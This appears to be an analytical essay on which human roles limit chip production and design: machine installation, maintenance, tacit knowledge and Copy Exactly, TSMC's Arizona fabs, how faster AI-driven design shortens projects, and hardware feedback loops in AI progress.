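Some etching chambers need maintenance every month, so even a fab whose software made every decision would soon lose output if nobody opened the machines. People also install new machines, repair broken ones and make sure machines of the same type give the same results. One person often supplies both the manual skill and the judgment for these jobs, but a company could automate one without the other.

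| Job | Manual part | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a machine | Moving, connecting and aligning its modules | Deciding whether a small deviation matters |
| Qualifying it for production | Loading and measuring test wafers | Deciding when the results are good enough |
| Preventive maintenance | Cleaning chambers and replacing worn parts | Choosing the interval and noticing unusual wear |
| Diagnosing a failure | Taking readings and swapping parts | Choosing what to suspect first |
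| Matching chambers | Adjusting or replacing parts | Working out which difference affects the wafers |

### Installing a lithography machine

An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine fires a laser at droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off the light that prints the chip's pattern. Air absorbs this light, so the mirrors that guide it must sit in a vacuum. ASML, the only commercial supplier, has normally assembled each machine at its own factory, tested it, taken it apart and rebuilt it at the customer's fab.

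The best-documented installation is of a high-NA machine, the type that prints the finest lines, at Intel's site in Oregon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*, the machine weighs about 330,000 pounds (150 tonnes), and 250 engineers from ASML and Intel would need about six months to install it. That is 125 person-years if all of them worked on it full-time, which is unlikely. Intel shipped the parts in more than 250 crates inside 43 freight containers. Guru3D reported that calibration was then expected to take several weeks to months.

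ASML has since found a way to cut some of this work without automating it. As AleksandarK reported in *Intel Completes Second ASML High-NA EUV Machine Installation*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that engineers could now do a machine's first assembly at the customer's site, so nobody has to take it apart and rebuild it.

Few people have installed a high-NA EUV machine. By mid-2025 ASML had shipped six but recorded revenue for only three, according to Bits&Chips, presumably because getting a new machine accepted takes a long time. SK hynix finished assembling the first one intended for production in September 2025, after five development machines (van Gerven (2025), *SK Hynix installs high-NA EUV production tool*). The Belgian research centre imec announced another installation in March 2026 (*imec installs advanced high NA EUV system* (2026)). Software trained on installation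 records would therefore have only a handful of examples of this model, although older EUV machines share many of its parts.

The machine also needs regular servicing. Tin gradually dirties the collector, which is the mirror closest to the hot droplets. The parts that produce the droplets also wear out. Service engineers replace these modules and realign the machine, mostly by following written procedures. They need judgment to work out why the light has weakened when the cause could be a dirty mirror, a badly aimed laser or a faulty sensor.

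### Matching one chamber to another

An etching machine usually has several chambers that run the same recipe. Suppose hole depth within each chamber varies with a standard deviation of 1 nanometre, and the fab accepts holes within 3 nanometres of the target. If the average depth in every chamber is on target, about 0.3% of holes fall outside the limits. If half the chambers etch 1 nanometre too deep on average and the other half 1 nanometre too shallow, the share rises to 2.3%.

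A controller could hide a difference between etching chambers by giving each one its own etching time, though the holes might still differ in shape. An engineer has to decide whether to accept the correction or look for the physical cause, which could be a worn part, a leaking valve or a slightly different hose.

Unmatched chambers are a common cause of variation between wafers, which is still a problem on new processes. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* describes a report that Intel had solved this problem on its 18A process, which runs at two sites. The article notes that more consistent wafers don't necessarily have fewer defects.

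### When to clean and what to repair

Choosing a maintenance interval is a judgment that software can take over fairly easily. Suppose that cleaning a chamber costs $30,000 in lost output and an unexpected failure costs $200,000:

| Days between cleanings | Chance of failure before the next one | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | $1,700 |
| 30 | 5% | $1,333 |
| 45 | 20% | $1,556 |

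The fab should clean every 30 days. It can estimate the failure rates from its own logs, because it has many similar chambers and cleans them often.

Diagnosis is harder, but part of it is also arithmetic. If the pressure in a chamber is too high, there might be a 50% chance that the pump is failing, a 30% chance of a leak and a 20% chance that the gauge is wrong. Replacing the pump takes eight hours, a leak test takes one hour and checking the gauge takes ten minutes. The technician should check the gauge first, even though it is the least likely cause, because that check offers the best chance of finding the fault per minute spent. Software could give the same advice for any fault with a known history, but a technician would still have to open the panel.

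Some differences between fabs come from working hours rather than skill. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said that a machine that breaks down at 1 a.m. gets fixed at 2 a.m. in Taiwan, but the next morning in the United States (quoted in Rest of World). An AI system that diagnosed the fault overnight would help only if a person or robot was there to repair the machine.

### Maintenance robots

In December 2024, Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robotic arm on a mobile base. A human operator controls it as it cleans etching chambers and replaces consumable parts (Price, 2024, *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*). It works with sub-micron precision, and it is mobile because a separate robot for each machine would cost too much (The Robot Report).

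Notebookcheck reports that Dextro installs consumable parts more than twice as accurately as people do by hand. This matters because a ring that sits slightly off-centre around a wafer can make the plasma etch one side differently from the other. More consistent installation should also remove some of the need for judgment, since engineers would have fewer differences between chambers to explain.

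Notebookcheck reports that Lam's Dextro robot was already working in several fabs and servicing 50 to 100 chambers that need monthly maintenance. If one robot covered that many, it would do about two or three jobs a day. Electronics Era describes it as in use in advanced fabs worldwide. These accounts rely on Lam, which sells the robot. Twice the accuracy doesn't mean that a fab needs half as many technicians. People still operate Dextro, and they presumably also take the machine offline, bring the robot to it and deal with stuck or broken parts.

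Deployment still seems to be at an early stage in 2026. Samsung, for example, doesn't plan to start using maintenance robots until 2028.

### Tacit knowledge and Copy Exactly

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but have not written down. A technician may know that one valve tends to stick in humid weather, which would take a minute to record. They may also know how a bolt feels when a seal has seated properly, which is harder to describe. A fab can depend on physical details that nobody knows are important, so no expert could pass them on.

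Small physical differences between sites caused problems when Intel moved processes from its development fab to its factories. The length of a cooling hose once had a catastrophic effect on a process. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 65 nm yields already at 90 nm level* quotes Steven Megli, a plant manager in Arizona, as saying that a difference in humidity could change the yield substantially. His team spent weeks reproducing the air quality of the Oregon fab where Intel had developed the process.

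Intel had previously let each factory choose newer machines and improve the recipes. On its 0.8-micron process, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and yields took about a year to catch up. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, blames "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output on an earlier process. Intel was also under pressure from Japanese competitors, which often undersold it on its own products, as its former chairman Craig Barrett recalls in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009).

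Intel's solution, Copy Exactly, requires a new factory to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Engineers compare the two sites in four stages:

1. They match what goes into each machine, such as gas flows, temperatures and electrical power.
2. They match the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film.
3. They match simple test structures, such as capacitors.
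4. They match the finished chips.

If a comparison fails, they have to find the cause. They may not adjust another setting to compensate, because that could disturb a property that nobody measures. Engineers can still propose improvements, but all the sites have to adopt them at nearly the same time.

The first two factories to use the method, on Intel's 0.5-micron process, matched the development fab's yields from the start. Engineers also solved problems faster. When the metal wiring on some chips proved unreliable, they only had to check the few places where the factories differed. That left two possible causes, and within a week an experiment showed that someone had mistyped a number in a recipe.

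These results suggest that much of the earlier delay came from differences between factories, not from a lack of skilled people. Copying let Intel transfer a process that its engineers did not fully understand. It still required experts, since engineers from both sites inspected each other's production lines. The method also requires a working factory to copy, so it can't replace the engineers who develop a new process.

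### TSMC's start in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab is a more recent test of how well know-how transfers. The company sent about 600 American recruits to its most advanced mass-production fab, in Tainan, for training that typically took one to two years. Rest of World spoke to more than 20 current and former employees in 2024. American trainees said they had mostly watched others work and meetings were in Mandarin. They could not upload work documents to Google's translation service, and some of the Taiwanese colleagues assigned to help them were too busy to do so. TSMC did not respond to the publication's detailed questions.

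In July 2023 TSMC postponed the start of production at its Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said that too few workers had the expertise to install equipment in a chip factory (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*). Quartz cited a report that a task force of more than 500 experienced workers would come from Taiwan to help. Construction unions suspected that TSMC was using the shortage as an excuse to bring in cheaper labour. The two sides reached an agreement late that year, according to Fortune (2024).

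The fab then achieved good yields. In October 2024, TSMC's US president, Rick Cassidy, said its yield was 4% better than at comparable sites in Taiwan (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*). High-volume production began in the same quarter, so Cassidy's figure probably came from a small number of wafers. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, described the yield or defect density as "almost equal to Taiwan". Both statements come from the company, but customers such as Apple would notice if yields were poor enough to limit supply.

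TSMC's Arizona fab shows that the company can move its know-how overseas within a few years, but not that it can do so without sending staff from Taiwan. About half of the fab's 2,200 employees in early 2024 had come from Taiwan. In May 2025 the fab had 3,000 employees. More than half were American hires, and most of the rest were there temporarily to train others (Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025)). A year later, more than 1,000 engineers from Taiwan were nearing the end of three-year postings, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026).

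The second fab should show how much the local staff have learned. TSMC finished the building in 2025, and Chen reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) that equipment would start moving in during the fourth quarter of 2026. Volume production is due in the second half of 2027. TSMC will have six to fifteen months to install the machines and get them to make good chips consistently, and customers will also have to qualify their designs on the new line (GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026)). If TSMC meets this schedule with far fewer people from Taiwan, the know-how will have proved easier to teach than the first fab's delay suggested.

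### How many people fabs need

TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs to create 6,000 direct jobs, and about 30,000 construction workers have worked on the project (Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026)). Most of TSMC's workers there are engineers, who need a degree, or technicians, who don't. Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025) reported that there were far too few qualified people for the planned growth, though Arizona had plenty who could learn. The US government tied $65 million of workforce funding to the project, according to NIST, which published the project's community impact report.

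The best-known national estimate of the worker shortage comes from an industry lobby, the Semiconductor Industry Association. In 2023 it projected that American chip companies would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and might fail to fill 67,000 of them. The association benefited from a high number because it was campaigning for public money for training and for easier immigration. The estimate also predates today's AI agents. It is a poor measure of the shortage of human judgment because it counts jobs, most of which include a lot of routine work.

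### Can software learn the know-how?

Some people in the industry regard know-how as the most fundamental human bottleneck, because money alone doesn't seem to buy it. Samsung can order the same lithography machines as TSMC, yet the press reported persistent yield problems on Samsung's 3-nanometre process. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's Wei said that developing a new process, building the capacity and ramping up production now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". But that period includes research and construction, so it doesn't show how long it takes to acquire know-how. TSMC also has an interest in persuading investors that newcomers can't catch up quickly.

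The opposing view is that logs, sensors and video record most of what an expert notices. For example, engineers took up to a week to find Intel's mistyped recipe, but a program that compared the two factories' recipes could have listed every difference in seconds. Cameras and laser scanners could find differences between the factories' pipes and hoses. A robot with force sensors can record how hard it tightened each bolt, which a technician rarely writes down.

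Engineers don't have to be in the building to exercise much of their judgment either. While the Arizona fab was behind schedule, TSMC had some of its engineers there work remotely for the fab in Tainan. If a person can help run a fab from another continent, an AI model with access to the same data could probably do part of that job. Current models running on TSMC's own computers could also have translated the trainees' documents and meetings, removing one of the obstacles the trainees described.

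Bad records are a more serious difficulty. Five former employees told Rest of World that TSMC engineers sometimes faked data or showed managers and customers only the favourable results, in some cases just to reduce their workload. A model trained on such records would learn what people reported even where it differed from what happened. Records can also leave out obvious facts, as when the agent that made X-ray mirrors ran its machine with an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the glass.

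AI had made only a modest difference to TSMC's own fabs by January 2026, when Wei put the productivity gain at 1% or 2%. That figure mostly reflects older systems, and it covers the whole operation of a fab, not just maintenance. Any large chipmaker has the records to run a better test of AI in maintenance. It could give a current model the logs and images from a few hundred past breakdowns, including only what was recorded before anyone had found the cause, and compare the model's first suggestion with an experienced engineer's.

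If the model did as well as the engineer, fabs would still need technicians, but they could be less experienced. A recruit could train for a few weeks and then follow the model's instructions through a headset, instead of spending a year or more in Tainan. Judging by feel whether a seal is properly seated would probably take longer to automate than diagnosis, because a robot has to learn it by handling real machines, and a machine can't be used for production while the robot practices on it.

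## How fast the human bottlenecks could disappear

A step in a project is a bottleneck if speeding it up would shorten the whole project. Suppose a chip's logic wafer takes four months to process and its memory takes six, and both start on the same day. Finishing the logic a month sooner saves no time, because the packager still has to wait for the memory. Automating a step that isn't a bottleneck may cut costs, but customers will wait just as long for the chip.

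People are only one possible bottleneck in a project. Suppose a chip company and its foundry could hire any number of tireless experts for free. The experts would speed up writing RTL, debugging and tracing yield losses, so the limits on those jobs are human. They could not make a film grow faster on a wafer, which is a physical limit, or print more wafers than the foundry's lithography machines can handle, which is a capital limit.

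Building factories has the longest lead times. SemiWiki reported that TSMC's C.C. Wei said in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* says leading-edge chip design takes 18–36 months. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, which wants to shorten that time. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

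| Step | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a leading-edge chip | 18–36 months | People, and the running time of design tools |
| Processing a 2-nanometre wafer | About 4 months | Physics, and queues for machines |
| Getting new packaging equipment | At least 7–9 months | Suppliers' capacity |
| Building a fab | 2–3 years | Construction and equipment |
| Ramping up a fab | 1–2 years | People, machines and trial wafers |

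### What faster design would save

Suppose a chip needs 21 months of design and then 11 months of fabrication, packaging, bring-up and qualification, or 32 months in all. If AI made design ten times faster, the project would take 13.1 months, a speed-up of 2.4 times. If design took no time at all, the project would still take 11 months, a speed-up of only 2.9 times. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

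speed-up = (D + M) ÷ (D/s + M)

where D is the time before tape-out, M is the time after it, and s is how many times faster design becomes.

The 21 months is near the low end of Sequoia's range. Of the 11 months after tape-out, processing a 2-nanometre wafer takes about four, and assembly and test take one or two. That leaves five or six for bring-up and qualification. For comparison, OpenAI's Jalapeño took 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, and its deployment is planned for about 13 months after that.

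| Project | Before tape-out | After tape-out | Total | With design ten times faster | With instant design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 21 months | 11 months | 32 months | 13.1 months (2.4×) | 11 months (2.9×) |
| Jalapeño | 16 months | 13 months | 29 months | 14.6 months (2.0×) | 13 months (2.2×) |
| Slowest in Sequoia's range | 36 months | 11 months | 47 months | 14.6 months (3.2×) | 11 months (4.3×) |

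Most chips now also need a respin. If a respin adds two months of redesign and five of fabrication and packaging, the 32-month project takes 39 months. Making all the design work ten times faster cuts this to 18.3 months, including 5.2 for the respin. Finding the fatal bug before tape-out would save more than a quarter of that time, so good verification becomes more valuable as the rest of design gets faster.

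A company can also work on several chips at once. Faster design would let it release new chips more often, even if each still took 11 months to get from tape-out to customers.

### Are agents improving fast enough?

One argument for rapid change is that design agents have improved quickly. In the projects described earlier, people usually chose the instruction set or the architecture. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (18 November 2026) describes a processor for which AI systems also developed the instruction set, the architecture and the compiler, which translates programs into the processor's instructions. The AI systems took the design to a finished layout. On 25 programs, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a modern conventional processor core.

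People still chose what the chip should be good at. They selected the 25 programs and let the agents use ten of them to tune the design, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). Keeping the other 15 hidden makes it less likely that the agents merely fitted the chip to the ten they used. But the result comes from a layout, not a manufactured chip, and a processor core is much smaller than an AI accelerator.

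The same start-up's earlier chip, Redwood, is an accelerator for robots and drones, and it runs language models on an FPGA. Two architects wrote the specification, and the AI system designed and verified the chip in under two weeks, according to 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, a Chinese report based on company material. When the architects change the specification, the system can rebuild and retest the hardware within 48 hours, except for whole-chip runs, which have to wait for the design tools. Those runs may limit how much further agents can speed up design.

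Foundries and chip companies can train AI models on their own recipes and RTL, which are secret and so mostly missing from the training data of general models. NVIDIA trained its ChipNeMo and BugNeMo models on internal material, including the RTL and architecture documents of every graphics processor it had designed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. Junior designers can now ask a model how a block works instead of interrupting a senior engineer.

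Start-ups are trying to do without secret data. The design start-up Cognichip has more than ten million training samples that it designed itself or generated with software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. Ricursive's founders also prefer synthetic data, partly to keep customers' designs separate. Synthetic data should work well for digital circuits, because a simulator can score an invented design as accurately as a real one. It will work less well for manufacturing, where the simulator may leave out an effect that ruins the wafer. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle for outside AI companies than for TSMC, which already has the data.

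### When checking takes months

Design agents can check most of their work in a simulator, but a new manufacturing recipe has to be tested on real wafers. Suppose each experiment takes two months to reach a useful electrical test, and a fab needs six experiments in a row to raise its yield, so the ramp takes a year. An AI system that needed only three experiments would save six months. One that still needed six but analysed each result instantly would save only the time engineers now spend on analysis.

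The fab could run more experiments in parallel, but they would take up machines that could be making wafers for customers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometre capacity was still short in September 2026. Process data are therefore scarce partly because machines are scarce. Better simulators would help, and so would AI that learns more from each wafer.

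Even without experiments, a wafer spends months in the fab, but it may spend much of that time waiting. In a simple queue model with random arrivals, the average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) times the processing time, where u is the share of time the machine is busy. If the machine is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 19 times the processing time, and at 80% it is four times. Fabs keep their machines busy because they are expensive, but a company that bought more of them could finish each wafer sooner.

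Meeting Rapidus's target of 50 days per wafer would shorten the illustrative project by about 2.3 months. Combined with tenfold faster design, it would reduce the total to 10.8 months, slightly less than the project would take with instant design and unchanged fabrication time.

Qualification is partly physical too. A common reliability test runs sample chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to imitate years of use. Testing at a higher temperature is faster but can cause failures that would never happen in normal use. Customers decide how much testing to require, though. A company that designs chips for its own data centres can install a few hundred while the tests continue, but a carmaker has much less freedom to do that.

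### AI that improves its own chips

Faster design matters more if better chips also lead to better AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes two feedback loops in hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories can produce better chips. More capable AI then runs on those chips and improves the next ones. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, which make more chips.

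Progress speeds up if doubling the total research done more than doubles chip performance per dollar. Suppose chip performance per dollar is proportional to total research raised to the power r, and AI running on a fixed budget of those chips does all the research. Each doubling of total research then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 6 and 3 months when r = 2, or about 17 and 24 months when r = 0.5.

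Davidson and colleagues cite historical data in which each doubling of hardware research coincided with about five doublings of performance per dollar, which would make r about 5. They expect r to be lower when thinking increases without more experiments, and as chips approach physical limits. They roughly estimate a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop alone would accelerate, and 80% for the chip-production loop. These estimates exclude human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

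The sequence of 12, 6 and 3 months assumes that better chips appear as soon as AI has designed them. If manufacture and testing take 11 months, AI researchers have to keep using the old chips until then, and progress from hardware comes in steps. Davidson and colleagues write that a new design can go into production within weeks, but that it would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. If the new chip were twice as fast and made up all of that year's production, the world's AI computing power would triple instead of doubling. That is 50% more than with the old design, after a wait of almost two years.

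### Ricursive's plan

Ricursive Intelligence, the start-up Goldie and Mirhoseini founded after their work on AlphaChip, wants to build the chip-technology loop as a business. By January 2026 it had raised $335 million, according to The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026).

Ricursive's founders described their plan on a podcast shortly after starting the company, as transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. They would start by speeding up design for companies that already make chips, such as NVIDIA, AMD and Arm, and release a first product within a year. Later, any company with a large enough workload could order a custom chip without employing designers. They call this "designless", after the "fabless" companies that design chips but leave manufacturing to foundries. In a third phase, according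 to the blog post *Ricursive*, the company would develop its own chips and AI models together.

Mirhoseini argues that designers can't properly fit chips and AI models to each other today because chips take so much longer to develop than models. Faster design would only partly help. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes about three months, so a laboratory could train three models in a row during the 11 months after tape-out. Even with instant design, the chip would arrive after the model it was designed for had been replaced. The company would still have to guess what later models would need, as OpenAI did for Jalapeño.

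In late 2026 Ricursive Intelligence released Ripple-65B Preview, a language model trained for $32 million. A private version runs the company's chip-design platform, according to its announcement, *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. The company describes the model as a way to "begin closing the loop" between AI and hardware. So far, it has published work only on the easier half of that loop, in which engineers shaped the model to suit NVIDIA's existing chips. The announcement gives scores for coding but none for chip design.

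There is some evidence that AI models can improve AI hardware. AlphaEvolve improved a circuit in Google's TPU, and a model running on Redwood found improvements to Redwood's own timing and software, according to 华尔街见闻. No one has shown that the better hardware in either case led to a better AI model, which would complete the loop.

### Building more factories

Automating the chip-production loop requires robots that can do the work that construction workers, equipment installers and technicians do now. Davidson and colleagues expect this loop to be automated last because the jobs are so varied and robotics has progressed slowly. For example, a robot that replaces parts in an etching chamber can't pour a foundation or install a lithography machine.

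TSMC is meanwhile expanding with human labour. In October 2026 Wei said the company had nearly 25 building projects under way worldwide, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). TSMC also announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan and aims to start volume production there in the first half of 2028. It had probably begun preparing the site before the announcement, since that leaves only 15 to 20 months. Production at its second Arizona fab is now due in the third quarter of 2027, near the early end of the previous schedule. Well-run projects can therefore save a few months without new kinds of robots.

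Know-how also limits where a company can expand. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that TSMC gives its newest process priority for land in Taiwan because the fabs have to work closely with its researchers. If AI systems could carry that knowledge to another site, TSMC could start a new process in several countries at once, though it might still prefer not to. Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing cooperation with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, but insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared fab.

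Money is another limit, and people decide how much to spend. In January 2026 Wei said he was "very nervous" about investing $52–56 billion that year, since a mistake would be disastrous and a fab takes about three years to build (reported by Tom's Hardware). By July, executives had become more confident about demand and TSMC had raised the budget to $60–64 billion, although nothing about construction had changed. An AI system that forecast demand better might have persuaded them to spend more in 2023, early enough to add capacity for 2026.

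### Lithography, memory and packaging

If factories are full, easier design mostly changes which chips they make. Amazon has been taping out more AI chips, and its chip-design subsidiary, Annapurna, has received more of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, Chen reported in September. NVIDIA and Apple still take the largest shares. New companies with excellent AI-designed chips would have to compete with them for the same wafers.

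Lithography is one limit on wafer production. Suppose, for illustration, that an EUV machine prints one layer on 150 wafers an hour and runs for 80% of the year. It prints about 1.05 million layers a year, enough for about 33,000 wafers at 32 layers each. If process engineers or an AI system removed four of those layers, the same machine could print about 37,500 wafers, 14% more. Good judgment can therefore increase what existing machines produce, but it can't remove the limit they set.

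TSMC said in July that it orders machines far enough ahead and foresaw no bottlenecks in its planned expansion. It may not be able to expand much faster than planned, though. In April, Wei said the company was trying hard to bring equipment deliveries forward while supply remained "very tight". TSMC has also converted machines from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production, which adds capacity sooner than building a fab.

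TSMC also uses its 3-nanometre process for the logic dies in high-bandwidth memory, so making more memory for AI chips can leave fewer wafers for the processors.

Packaging capacity is also short. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported Wei's description of the shortage in July. Equipment lead times had reached eight months by October, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. According to market rumours, TSMC's output will be 200,000 or more wafers a month in 2027. In July, though, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them, and Chen reported fears that this would delay deliveries. So what looked like a capital limit was partly a wait for people at TSMC to make a decision.

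These shortages limit the chip-technology loop, but they also strengthen the case for it. When a company can't buy more wafers, a design that gets 30% more work out of each one is worth about as much as 30% more capacity, and doesn't require a new building.

### What people in the industry expect

Bill Dally of NVIDIA said in 2026 that the company was still "a long way" from AI designing chips without human input, but he gave no date. He most wants AI to shorten verification, the step that takes the longest, and he expects specialised agents to divide up a chip much as human teams do. NVIDIA uses AI at every level of design, so Dally knows AI's weaknesses well. But he was describing design with no human input, and most engineering jobs could disappear well before that.

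In spring 2026, Verkor, the start-up behind the Design Conductor agent, made a more optimistic forecast of three to six months to tape-out. If that is right and everything afterwards still takes 11 months, the whole project will shrink from 29–47 months to 14–17.

Other start-ups already describe a smaller human role. Stelios Diamantidis, Cognichip's chief product officer, said in November that its system develops and verifies several alternatives, and engineers then choose the one they prefer. *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that William Wang, who runs ChipAgents, wants to move from assistants to agents that carry out "meaningful engineering work". Investors have given ChipAgents about $134 million in under a year, which shows that they expect large savings but isn't evidence that those savings have been achieved.

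Foundry schedules imply much slower change in manufacturing. TSMC plans volume production of A14, the generation after its 2-nanometre process, in 2028, and expects to start using high-NA lithography machines in 2030. If Wei expected AI to halve the five to seven years a new process takes, these dates would probably be earlier. But foundries have good reasons to promise customers only what they are sure of, and TSMC chose most of these dates before the latest agents existed.

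### A likely order

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, then chip technology, then chip production. Within chip technology, design should change sooner than process development, because simulators can test a design quickly without a wafer. The table breaks the work down further.

| Human role, from first to shrink to last | Main reason for its place | What would show that it is wrong |
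|---|---|---|
| Writing RTL and tests, running layout tools | Tools check the results within hours or days | In 2028, companies that use agents still need as many engineers per chip |
| Choosing between designs for a fixed workload, and most debugging | Agents can measure alternatives, but rare bugs appear late | Chips verified mainly by agents need more respins than others |
| Analog design on the newest processes | Kits are confidential and wiring effects are strong | Agents produce working 2-nanometre clock circuits while people still debug most RTL |
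| Tuning recipes and tracing yield losses | Each test uses wafers and takes weeks | A foundry cuts its process teams before chip companies cut their design teams |
| Maintaining and installing machines | Robots have to learn on expensive equipment | Robots do most maintenance in a leading fab before 2030 |
| Deciding what to build and how much to invest | Few people do it, and results take years | A company lets AI set a chip's workload and budget but keeps a large verification team |

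The evidence is strongest for the first row. Agents already do this work on smaller designs, and companies have a strong reason to automate more of it. Sequoia Capital estimates that labour makes up 50–70% of the cost of designing a chip, which is $300–455 million for a 3-nanometre design costing $600–650 million. If agents removed 90% of the labour, the design would still cost roughly $220–360 million. More companies could then afford their own chips, so the total number of engineers might fall much less than the number per chip.

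The middle rows are less certain. Process engineers could keep their jobs longer than analog designers because foundries move cautiously, or lose them sooner because foundries have better records than any chip company. A foundry could also automate much of its yield analysis without telling anyone. Outsiders would notice only if new fabs reached normal yields in less than Wei's one to two years.

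Engineers' lack of trust in AI may delay all of these changes. At Google, an engineer or team was responsible for each block of the TPU, and Goldie recalled that the AlphaChip researchers showed these engineers new results every week for a couple of years. An engineer who chose the AI's layout over their own took the blame if it failed, so the AI had to be better on every measure before they would use it. An agent that is ready in 2027 might therefore not replace many people until 2029. A start-up with no engineers to persuade could move sooner, and competition from it might convince the larger companies.

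The last row depends least on what AI can do, since replacing a few executives would save little labour. Delegation could still come early if speed became more important than cost. If agents could finish a design in a few weeks but a company's board took three months to approve each chip, board approval would become the longest step before tape-out.
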